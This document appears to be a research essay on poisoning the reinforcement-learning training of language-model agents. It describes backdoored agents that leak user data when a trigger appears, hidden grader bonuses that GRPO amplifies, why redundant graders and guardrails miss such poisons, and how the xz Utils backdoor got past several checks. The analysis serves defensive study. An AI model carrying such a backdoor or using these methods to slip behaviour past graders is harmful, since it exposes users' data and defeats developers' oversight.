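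On a simulated customer-service benchmark, 200 of 4,000 training samples carried the attack. The student leaked data in every triggered test, while its success rate on the tasks rose from 23 to 44 percent. In the web experiment, about 1,200 of 54,000 samples carried the attack, and the student leaked data in 92 percent of tests. The trigger in both experiments was the same hidden instruction that had misled the teacher. Students that had not been trained on the poisoned samples already followed it in 17 percent of customer-service tests and 41 percent of web tests.

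Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, were poor at finding the poisoned samples. The best result was AprielGuard's on the web data, where it caught 69 percent with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 poisoned samples, and in a related web experiment 225 were enough for a backdoor to begin to appear. On the customer-service data, the same guardrail caught 10 percent. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agent as it worked did little better. One reduced leaks in the web tests from 92 to 85 percent, and neither reduced them in customer service. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for unusual changes in a model's weights, on models backdoored before the developer obtained them. It flagged every attack, but also at least 97 percent of harmless tasks.

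The backdoor that survived later GRPO training was in a customer-service agent. Training on 200 clean tasks raised the agent's task success from 35 to 45 percent, but the trigger still worked in over 99 percent of tests. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the reward could not discourage the leak. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that rewarding task success might even reinforce such a backdoor, but they didn't test this.

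### Hidden bonuses and correlated tasks

No published experiment appears to have tested a hidden bonus or correlated tasks as an adaptive poison. Several come close to testing the bonus. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that respond to a trigger by sending out the user's credentials alongside the tool call the user wanted. Their reward had three terms for the quality of tool calls, one that rewarded the malicious call when the trigger was present, and one that penalized it otherwise. However, supervised training had already installed the backdoor, which worked on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and adding the reward changed this by no more than 0.2 percentage points. With so little room for improvement, the experiment can't show whether the bonus alone would have installed the backdoor.

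In other experiments, the attacker doesn't have to hide the reward from an honest grader. *bi-GRPO* (2025) directly rewards a model for harmful answers when the trigger is present and for safe ones when it is absent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a score for dangerous advice to a checkable score for following instructions, but gives the two equal weight and doesn't try to conceal the first. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, attacked a commercial service that trains models in environments supplied by its users. Training in a harmful environment completely undid a model's safety training for as little as $20.

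Their defense probes the reward function to find out which behavior it rewards. In their tests, this sufficiently limited learning from harmful rewards while still allowing learning from benign ones. A developer could probe a purchased grader similarly, although a small bonus for an innocent-looking import would be harder to recognize than a reward for harm.

The closest evidence on correlated tasks comes from an experiment without an attacker. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent that could search the web and run Python. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 math problems. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a source label, to the factual questions only. The agent learned to search when it saw the cue. On school math problems, where searching is useless, one cue raised the share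 of searches from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. The reward depended on the final answer, so a needless search didn't lower the reward as long as the agent ignored the result.

The habit didn't always form. When Yang and colleagues added programming-related cues to the math problems instead, the agent showed little tendency to run Python needlessly on factual questions. Its accuracy on the math problems had barely improved during training, while its accuracy on the factual questions had risen from about 45 to 75 percent. They conclude that the agent must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with that tool. Cues whose wording was unrelated to searching also had little effect, at most 3.5 points, even when added to the factual questions.

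A web search is a legitimate action, and the researchers chose the correlation to study it. A test of the poison would need tasks that favor behavior the developer doesn't want, under graders that the attacker hasn't touched. Yang and colleagues found a remedy for their case. A language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then raised needless searches by 0.3 points at most, with no general loss of accuracy. The judge could catch these searches because the researchers already knew which behavior to look for.

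## What redundant graders do and do not guarantee

Every grader sometimes passes a wrong solution, but different graders make at least partly different mistakes. With redundant graders, a wrong solution earns a reward only if it passes all of them, so adding graders should make undeserved rewards rare.

Suppose that each of the three graders in the payments example accepts 10 percent of wrong functions, and that their mistakes are independent. All three then accept 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of the wrong functions. If half the model's attempts are wrong and every correct one passes, a single grader gives about 9 percent of its rewards to wrong functions, while the three together give about 0.1 percent. Requiring all three to agree also rejects more correct functions. If each grader independently rejects 5 percent of them, the three together reject about 14 percent.

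The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that graders fail independently. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a similar experiment in software engineering by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Different developers wrote programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it too. Wheeler suggests that an unusually complex part of a specification can cause several programmers to make mistakes.

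Redundancy helps much less when graders share mistakes. Suppose that 5 percent of wrong functions pass every grader, perhaps because the prompt is ambiguous about refunds, and that each grader accepts 10 percent overall. Three graders together then accept just over 5 percent, about fifty times as many as if their mistakes were independent, and adding graders that share the same mistakes can't reduce the figure below 5 percent. That is still about half the error rate of a single grader, so redundancy remains worthwhile against wrong solutions. It doesn't help against the payments function with its import, because that function is a correct solution.

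### Why agreement doesn't exclude the side behavior

Let y be an ordinary payments function and y′ the same function with the import, and suppose their checked features are the same, so φ(y) = φ(y′). Every grader then gives y and y′ the same verdict, so any reward computed from those verdicts is also the same, whether the rule requires unanimity, counts votes or takes an average. This holds for any number of graders. If the graders involve chance, as when they draw random inputs, each combination of verdicts has the same probability for y as for y′.

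The graders thus accept functions with the side behavior exactly as often as honest work. If 86 percent of ordinary correct functions pass all three graders, so do 86 percent of correct functions that contain the import. The proof doesn't depend on whether the graders' errors are independent, because no grader has made an error about anything it checks. The 10 percent figure is an average over wrong functions, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who submits correct ones.

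The proof is short because the definition of φ already assumes that the side behavior has no effect on any verdict. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular side behavior meets that condition, and even a small effect matters. Suppose that ordinary functions always pass, but each grader independently rejects 2 percent of functions that contain the import. All three graders would then accept only 94 percent of those functions, and ten such graders would all accept only 82 percent. Training would discourage the import unless the attacker made up the difference, for example with tasks that the model solves much more often when it uses the library. Redundancy can therefore strengthen a weak penalty on the import, but only if the graders already penalize it.

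### What agreement prevents

Agreement also blocks the hidden bonus, one of the four sources of reward for a poison. Suppose a dishonest supplier wrote the third grader, and the reward is the average of the three graders' scores. The first two give every correct function a 1. The third gives a correct function 1 if it has the import and 0.9 if it doesn't. The averages are 1 and about 0.967, a difference that a developer could easily overlook.

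GRPO amplifies even a small bonus for the import. In a group of eight correct functions, four of them with the import, the advantages before scaling are about 0.017 with the import and −0.017 without it. GRPO then divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns them into 1 and −1. A bonus a hundred times smaller would give essentially the same result, because the rewards in this group differ only by the bonus.

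If the reward is only the agreed verdict, all eight functions earn 1, and the third grader cannot give the import more. A poison must then work through a correlation between the side behavior and success, as the other three sources do. Agreement among graders does not break that correlation, because the graders reward the successes correctly.

A dishonest grader can still veto functions when acceptance must be unanimous, though. If the third grader rejects one in ten correct functions that lack the import, those functions pass 90 percent of the time, while correct functions with the import pass 100 percent of the time and so still have an advantage. A majority vote prevents this whenever the two honest graders both accept a function, but it also lets more wrong functions through, 2.8 percent instead of 0.1 percent in the example with independent errors. A developer who prefers unanimity can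 check whether the functions that only one grader rejects have something in common.

### When a majority recovers the true reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which voting succeeds. In the paper's model, every state of the world has a true reward, which a corruption function converts into an observed reward. The learner sees only the observed reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected high rewards by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

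Their first theorem shows that a learner can't succeed if corruption can take any form. They measure failure by regret, the true reward that a learner misses compared with one that knows which world it is in. Every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For any world with true rewards R, on a scale from 0 to 1, there is another in which the true rewards are 1 − R and the corruption exactly hides the reversal. A learner observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

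Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt. In the worst of these worlds, a learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones has a regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For 100 such states, the limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

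The difficulty goes away if the learner can observe each state's reward from several places. If at most q places are corrupt and more than 2q report on a state, most of the reports must be correct, so a majority vote gives the true reward. One report from a place known to be safe is also enough. Under these conditions, the learner finds all the true rewards in a finite expected time. If the places are graders, a group of three can tolerate one corrupt grader, as in the case of the dishonest supplier.

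The theorem assumes that every uncorrupted observer reports the true reward. A developer who knew about the import would value the payments function at less than 1, yet all three graders give it a 1. All three are therefore corrupt under the theorem's definition, even though nobody has tampered with them. Outvoting them would take at least four more graders that all marked the function down for its import. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, a learner can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every observer is corrupt in a consistent way.

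They also propose a remedy that needs no extra observers. The learner picks at random among the states with high observed reward rather than always taking the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its regret per step is at most about 0.06. This protection depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high observed reward. A successful poison makes the side behavior common among passing rollouts, so a random choice among them would often select it.

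### Graders that check different features

Real graders don't all check the same things. Each new kind of grader adds features to φ, leaving fewer outputs that differ only in unchecked ways, which is a good reason to diversify. If a fourth grader rejects any import that isn't on an approved list, and the attacker's library isn't on the list, the poison in the payments example fails. Another set of unit tests wouldn't stop it, even if their errors were independent of the other graders' errors.

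The method works for any side behavior the developer can name in advance, but an attacker who knows the graders can choose a behavior they don't check. Suppose a correct function leaves 40 yes-or-no choices open, such as whether to sort the payments first, so that 2⁴⁰ versions of it are possible. Graders that settle ten of those choices still leave 2³⁰ versions, more than a billion, and the attacker needs to use only one of the remaining 30 choices.

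Many checks also restrict a feature without fully determining it. A list of 200 approved libraries still leaves a choice among them, and an attacker may want the model to favor one. If the attack raises the model's use of that library from 50 to 90 percent of its programs, every program can still comply with the list. The side behavior is a tendency across many outputs, so a grader that scores one output at a time can't detect it.

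The broadest kind of grader is a language model told to object to anything the prompt didn't request. In principle, this brings the whole text into φ, but the judge can still miss things. Requiring approval from three judges like Blagoev and colleagues' largest would, if their errors were independent, cut acceptance of the inserted phrase from 37 to about 5 percent and acceptance of honest solutions from 96 to about 88 percent. That gap is large enough for training to suppress the phrase. But if judges miss the phrase because they concentrate on the task, they may well all miss it in the same cases. Honest programmers also add things that nobody requested, such as a check for malformed dates, so a judge that rejected every addition would penalize good work.

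Dividing the inspection among specialists creates another gap. Suppose one grader reads the payments function and another reads its settings file. The function loads whatever library the file specifies. Each is ordinary on its own, and only someone who reads both can tell what the program will load.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack on this principle. It consists of a configuration file and a wrapper, the code that passes requests to a model and processes its answers. The wrapper alters the model's answers only if both parts meet certain conditions. The researchers tested the attack on fifteen language and vision-language systems, and they argue that inspecting each part separately is likely to miss it.

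This attack bears on redundant graders only by analogy. It happens after deployment and changes neither the training data nor the model's weights, so it isn't evidence about what reward training would teach. It does illustrate how a developer could go wrong with graders, by concluding that a program is acceptable because each of its parts passed a separate inspection. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper's integrity at runtime and records its behavior.

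### A guarantee from comparing every bit

Redundancy can give a guarantee when the comparison covers everything. The best-known case concerns compilers, which translate human-readable source code into executables that computers run. Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in 1974 that someone could alter a compiler's executable so that it inserts malicious code into the programs it translates, including new copies of itself. Ken Thompson made the attack famous in a 1984 lecture. The compiler's source code stays clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack, and recompiling it with the altered compiler preserves the malicious code.

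Wheeler's defense, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler as a check on the first. In the simplest case, the supplier says that the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source code with itself. The check then has three steps:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its bits will almost certainly differ from the suspect's, because two compilers rarely translate a program identically, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
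2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

If the suspect matches its source code, it and the new compiler follow the same instructions, so they must produce the same bits from the same input. A mismatch means that the suspect differs from its source code or that one of the method's assumptions is false.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, tested the method on tcc, a small C compiler. The first comparison failed because of two innocent faults in tcc. It mishandled certain conversions of small numbers, and it left two bytes unset when it stored some constants. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the files matched exactly. In the 2009 dissertation, Wheeler also applied the method to GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp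 compiler, where it exposed the corruption.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The second compiler must interpret the source code the same way as the first. The compiler under test must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and the tester must control every setting that affects the result. The second compiler and the machines that run the check must also be free of tampering that would affect this result. Wheeler calls this a matter of justified confidence and suggests ways to increase it, such as using an old compiler from protected media or repeating the check with several compilers. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them to the same effect to escape detection, usually without knowing which ones the tester will choose.

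Knight and Leveson's finding matters little here because their programs had to agree on a million inputs, while the compilers have to handle only the source code under test. Two compilers might share an ordinary bug, but Wheeler considers it extremely unlikely that one would reproduce the other's sabotage by accident.

In the notation of the proof above, the comparison works because φ(y) is y itself. It checks every bit, so no side behavior can hide in an unchecked feature. But a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. If the source code is malicious, the executable will be too, so someone still has to read the source code.

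The prompt for the payments task allows countless correct programs, so a grader that compared the function's text with the reference solution would reject almost every correct function. A compiler's source code and settings, by contrast, determine every bit of the correct executable. A task that permits only one form of answer, a canonical output, is closer to the compiler's situation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

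A developer can also add redundancy after training by running many tests on the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell approvals by telling customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications.

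Their first construction can add such a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company holds the key and can slightly alter any application to reverse the classifier's answer. Nobody without the key can feasibly compute even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A thousand independent tests are then no better than one, because they all give the same results as they would on a clean classifier.

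This guarantee covers a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A second construction also defeats a tester who has the training data and every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that bases a classifier partly on random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

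These theorems concern classifiers and depend on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The attacker must also train the model, alter it afterward or control the random numbers, none of which a supplier of environments normally does. The theorems don't show that poisoning data could install such a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would leave statistical traces in the model.

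Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a proof that supports the same conclusion. It covers backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, the model has learned from those examples to separate triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and recover the rule to the same accuracy. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

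Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as triggers. When the secret rule depended on a single position, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both sets of models scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorized many of their training examples but couldn't recognize new triggers.

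The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggers, which an unsuspecting developer doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search a poisoned model for likely triggers and labeled them by the model's own responses. This worked well when a trigger had one or two strings of text. It needed more examples as the number of strings grew, and at ten strings most attempts failed. Kaneko extends the proof to poisoned preference data but doesn't discuss RLVR. The same reasoning may apply there if the attacker can only poison prompts, but the developer would still have to find some triggers first.

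## The xz Utils backdoor as a test of redundant checks

The XZ Utils backdoor is a real case of an attacker getting past several different checks at once. XZ Utils is an open-source package for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. *CVE-2024-3094 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies it as "Embedded Malicious Code", and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

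The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modified it to load a second library, which in turn loaded the XZ library.

### From first patch to malicious release

The attacker used the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021 and useful ones afterward. Lasse Collin, who had worked on the software since 2005, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In spring 2022, two accounts began complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin to hand over the project. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work,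 and by the end of June he described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Six months later, Jia Tan was adding changes to the project directly.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan put hidden code into the project's public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download and build. The archive contained an instruction, missing from the repository, that added the hidden code to the finished library. Without that instruction, the files do nothing, according to Collin's 2024 statement on the project's website. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March with an updated backdoor.

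Debian added 5.6.0 to its development branch two days after the release and to its testing branch on 5 March. Cox lists the Fedora 40 beta and the development version, Rawhide, as affected, while Red Hat's record lists Fedora 41 and Rawhide. Red Hat's commercial system never contained the bad releases. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify OpenSSH the way the attack required, so the backdoor couldn't work there. Jia Tan was still trying to spread the backdoor on 28 March, the day Debian learned of it, by asking Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1.

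### What each check examined

Maintainer review covers changes to source code that a person can read. Collin later reviewed the commits, the individual changes to the repository, and published a verdict on each in *XZ Utils review notes* (2024). Nearly all of Jia Tan's were sound or had ordinary mistakes. The hidden code was in binary files, which a reviewer can't read like source code. Such files were normal for this project, and its documentation had explained long before Jia Tan arrived that people had made many of the test files by hand and that no better source for them existed. Review also missed a single stray character in plain text that disabled a security feature in one of the ways of building the software.

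The test suite checks whether the library compresses and decompresses correctly, and the backdoor didn't change that. The suite may have run on the malicious files. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in 5.6.0 used them, but according to Collin's notes, the test script automatically tries to decompress every file of this kind. Such a test shows only whether the decompressor handles a file as expected, not what else the file is for.

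Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz did this for XZ Utils. A fuzzer won't report a backdoor that runs without crashing, and Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, conclude that the automatic checks now common in software projects can't detect backdoors. The attacker, Jia Tan, had also narrowed the check. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, describe how Jia Tan became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz in March 2023 and four months later had it test a version without a feature that the backdoor later relied on. The request was plausible because the feature was in fact incompatible with the fuzzing tools. OSS-Fuzz's software labeled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact with a history on the project.

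Distributions check that a new release builds, passes its tests and works with the rest of the system. They commonly build from a developer's release archive rather than the repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository. Developers routinely add generated files to their release archives, so it is not unusual for an archive to differ from the repository. The malicious instruction was in a file of this type.

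One check during packaging did detect errors caused by the backdoor, but people accepted the wrong explanation for them. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory faults, began reporting the errors in Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox calls a misdirection. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the malicious files, and gave an innocent reason for the change.

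The last check was the release's digital signature, which shows that the key's holder approved the archive and that nobody has altered it since. Jia Tan had created and signed both archives, so the signatures were valid and what they certified was true.

### A login that took half a second longer

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating a computer's performance. Over several weeks, remote logins on a Debian development system had used a surprising amount of processor time, and Valgrind had reported errors. Freund timed a login attempt under a username that didn't exist. The system took 0.299 seconds to refuse it with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the project's own release contained the backdoor. The Intercept (2024) called the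 discovery inadvertent, and Freund wrote in his message, posted on 29 March, that he was not a security researcher.

The delay came from work that the hidden code did whenever the login program started. None of the five checks measured the delay. OpenSSH login time isn't an obvious thing to test in a compression library, and OpenSSH's own developers would have had no reason to see the delay, because their version doesn't load that library.

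Testing more inputs would almost certainly not have revealed the backdoor's purpose, because Lins and colleagues report that it ran a command only for someone who held the attacker's secret key. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues resists testing in the same way. But their proof covers only a system's answers, not how long it takes to produce them, and the XZ attacker was careless about how long the backdoor took to run.

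### What later defenses would have caught

Arch Linux stopped using the release archive on 28 March and built XZ Utils from the repository instead. Haiku, another operating system, did the same two days later. Building from the repository would have made 5.6.0 harmless, since the repository lacked the instruction. In the Debian mailing-list discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that an attacker facing a distribution that builds from the repository would have put the instruction there. The reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository, so someone would have been more likely to notice it. Both points seem right, so an attacker who knew about the change could have adapted to it, but at a greater risk of being noticed.

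A distribution can also compare each archive with the repository. Josefsson writes in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* that the lack of such comparisons was one factor that made the attack possible. Archives have many legitimate differences from the repository, which are tedious for a person to go through. Josefsson therefore favors archives that anyone can regenerate exactly from the repository, so that any mismatch is suspicious. The archive for an earlier release, 5.4.5, contained wrong file-ownership data, and Jia Tan was evasive about the cause. Collin compared it with an archive built locally, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered file.

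Reproducible builds extend the comparison to the finished program. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and settings gets the same output, bit for bit. Comparing builds reveals tampering on the machine that built the program, but XZ's source archive was itself malicious. Rebuilding from it would have reproduced the backdoor, and Lins and colleagues warn that reproducibility doesn't help in this situation.

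Malka (2025), in *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack*, proposes a version that avoids the problem. A distribution would build the library a second time from an independently obtained archive and check that the two results match. An archive made directly from the repository would produce a clean library, so the bits would differ. However, Freund's analysis implies that this check could have missed the backdoor. The instruction took effect only during a Debian or Red Hat style package build, so a comparison under other conditions could have found two identical, clean libraries. As with Wheeler's compiler check, a match also doesn't rule out malicious code present in both sources.

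Two other proposals don't depend on where the instruction was. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build so that the stage that produces the library can't read the test files. This would block the route this attacker took, even if the instruction had been in the repository, but it wouldn't stop hidden code in files needed to build the library.

Kokkonis and colleagues instead compare behavior. Their tool, Lily, runs the old and new versions of a program on many inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of requests each makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if the new version makes a combination of requests that is unusual for it and that the old version didn't make on the same input. In tests on 13 programs, Lily caught backdoors in 90 percent of runs on single changes and 83 percent of runs on whole releases. It gave false alarms in 0.2 percent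 of runs on harmless single changes and 4.3 percent of runs on harmless releases.

Those tests included three real incidents but not XZ Utils, where random inputs would have been very unlikely to produce a message signed with the attacker's key. Kokkonis and colleagues also tested an attacker who plants examples of the bad behavior among the inputs that define normal behavior for Lily. Detection fell to 54 and 46 percent. A hardened mode restored it but produced false alarms in 2.5 percent of runs on single changes and 18 percent of runs on releases.

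Open Source Security (2025), a podcast, described the attack as nearly impossible to detect. Many defenses are possible, but most of them check for differences between the archive and the repository, which became an obvious place to look only after Freund's message. The attacker could see which comparisons distributions made in 2024 and would have planned differently if the distributions had made others.

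### How far the case carries over to training

The attack resembles an adaptive poison in that Jia Tan knew what each check examined, satisfied it and put the malicious part elsewhere. More compression tests or a second signature wouldn't have helped, just as adding graders doesn't help if none of them checks the poisoned feature. A poisoned model might also be discovered the way the backdoor was, since a developer could track quantities that no grader rewards, such as how often the model imports outside libraries.

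The case is weaker evidence about honest, independent checks. Jia Tan signed the releases, merged code, wrote many of the tests, had a say in the fuzzing and explained away the memory errors. The equivalent in the payments example would be an attacker who wrote one grader, adjusted another and answered the developer's questions about odd results. Packaging was the only one of the five checks outside the attacker's control, and even there Jia Tan and a few apparently fake accounts lobbied distributions to adopt the new version. Packaging failed too, so the attacker didn't need to control every check, but the case doesn't show how well five checks would have worked if the attacker hadn't influenced any of them.

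Recovery was also far easier than it would be for a model. Debian returned to an older version of XZ Utils on the day it learned of the backdoor. Collin traced the malicious files to eight commits and published clean releases two months later. Wikipedia's article *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that researchers still found the backdoor in several Debian images on a public download site in August 2025, but anyone with a copy of the software can check it for known malicious code.

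When a model learns to import the attacker's library, training stores the habit across many weights that also hold the coding skill learned from the same rollouts, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a file or line. The developer could restore a copy of the model saved before the poison arrived, but would have to know when that was and would lose everything the model had learned since. The prompts, starter files and grading code remain readable, so inspecting them is closer to the XZ case than inspecting the model is.

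An attacker also gains less from passing the checks once in training than in software. After a distribution accepted xz 5.6.0, every machine that installed it had the whole backdoor, whereas a single passing rollout changes a model only slightly.

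## How training amplifies a small preference

Training makes thousands of slight changes to a model, so even a faint preference can become a habit if the changes keep pointing the same way. GRPO can also make each change much larger than the preference behind it, as the earlier example of a dishonest grader showed. Written out, the advantage of a rollout is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group.

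### A bonus of one hundredth

Suppose eight payments functions all pass and earn a reward of 1. Two of them import the library, and a dishonest grader adds a hidden bonus of 0.01 to their reward. The mean reward is then 1.0025 and the standard deviation about 0.00433, so the two functions with the import get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. A bonus of 1 would produce the same advantages, because it would make both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation a hundred times larger.

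The same bonus matters far less if some functions fail:

| Group of eight, two with the bonus | Passes with the import | Passes without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Seven pass, one fails | +0.40 | +0.37 | −2.65 |
| Four pass, four fail | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 |

The gap between a passing function with the import and one without it is the bonus divided by the standard deviation. A single failure raises the standard deviation to about 0.33, which shrinks the gap from 2.31 to 0.03. Four failures shrink it to 0.02. The bonus therefore has its full effect only in groups where every function passes, so it has little effect until the model has learned the task. If attempts succeed independently, every function passes in 0.4 percent of groups at a pass rate of 50 percent, 43 percent at 90 percent and 92 percent at 99 percent.

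In the all-pass group, training also discourages six correct functions because they lack the import. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the correctness reward.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of G rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the update points from the failing rollouts toward the passing ones, with strength proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This quantity is 0.5 for an evenly split group and zero for a unanimous one, which they call silent. The same formula applies to an all-pass group with a bonus, because the rewards still take only two values. If the bonus splits eight rollouts two to six, the quantity is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. A bonus of 0.01 therefore turns a group that would have produced no update into one that reinforces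 the import almost as strongly as an evenly split group reinforces passing the task.

Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick used a dataset of 215,608 math problems that records Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would yield a silent group, and even with groups of 64, 17 percent would. These figures include groups in which every attempt fails, where a bonus would have the same effect only if the grader also gave it to failed attempts. In a simulated training run, the share of silent groups rose toward 100 percent as success rates improved. The simulation replaced the language model with a single adjustable number per problem, but *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of fully solved prompts also kept rising in a real run.

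*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same effect for a legitimate secondary reward. The main reward goes to answers that agree with the majority of the group, and a small extra term distinguishes among them. The extra term is too small to lift a dissenting answer above an agreeing one. But when all answers agree, its weight cancels out of the advantage and it determines the whole update. A developer who keeps a secondary reward small so that it can only break ties may not realize how strongly it affects training when answers tie.

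The effect can disrupt training without any attacker. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items and set the reward by how many of up to 40 people had named the item. When only one list of recommendations in a group matched an item, and only one person had named that item, the list got the same advantage as if everyone had named it. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, worked normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

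### Variants of the method

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) includes one in its formula. The constant protects against a hidden bonus only if it is large compared with the spread that the bonus creates. In the all-pass example, a constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages by about 2 percent. A constant of 0.1 would cut the +1.73 advantage to about +0.07, while an evenly split group without a bonus would keep advantages of about 0.83 instead of 1. The larger constant therefore looks like a useful safeguard, but this arithmetic doesn't show how it would affect learning on tasks that the model rarely solves.

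Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, a reason unrelated to poisoning. Without it, the advantages in the all-pass example are 0.0075 and −0.0025, about 230 times smaller. The bonus still pushes in the same direction every time, and nothing in an all-pass group opposes it, but its influence is now proportional to its size.

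Evidence on whether dropping the division harms training is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it helped when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made no difference on math problems with rewards of 0 or 1. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but failed to master the format.

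DAPO keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Its formula filters by correctness, so it discards all-pass groups even if a bonus makes their rewards differ. However, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes the same filter as discarding groups with uniform rewards. A developer who builds it that way would keep only the all-pass groups in which a bonus made the rewards differ. The filter would then concentrate training on the groups that the bonus influences most.

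Other work scales each reward separately before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA did this because GRPO can give different total rewards the same advantages. With two rollouts, for example, totals of 0 and 2 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1. Their method scales each reward within its group, then applies the developer's weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that plain GRPO favors whichever reward varies most, and it corrects for this by giving more weight to rewards that vary little.

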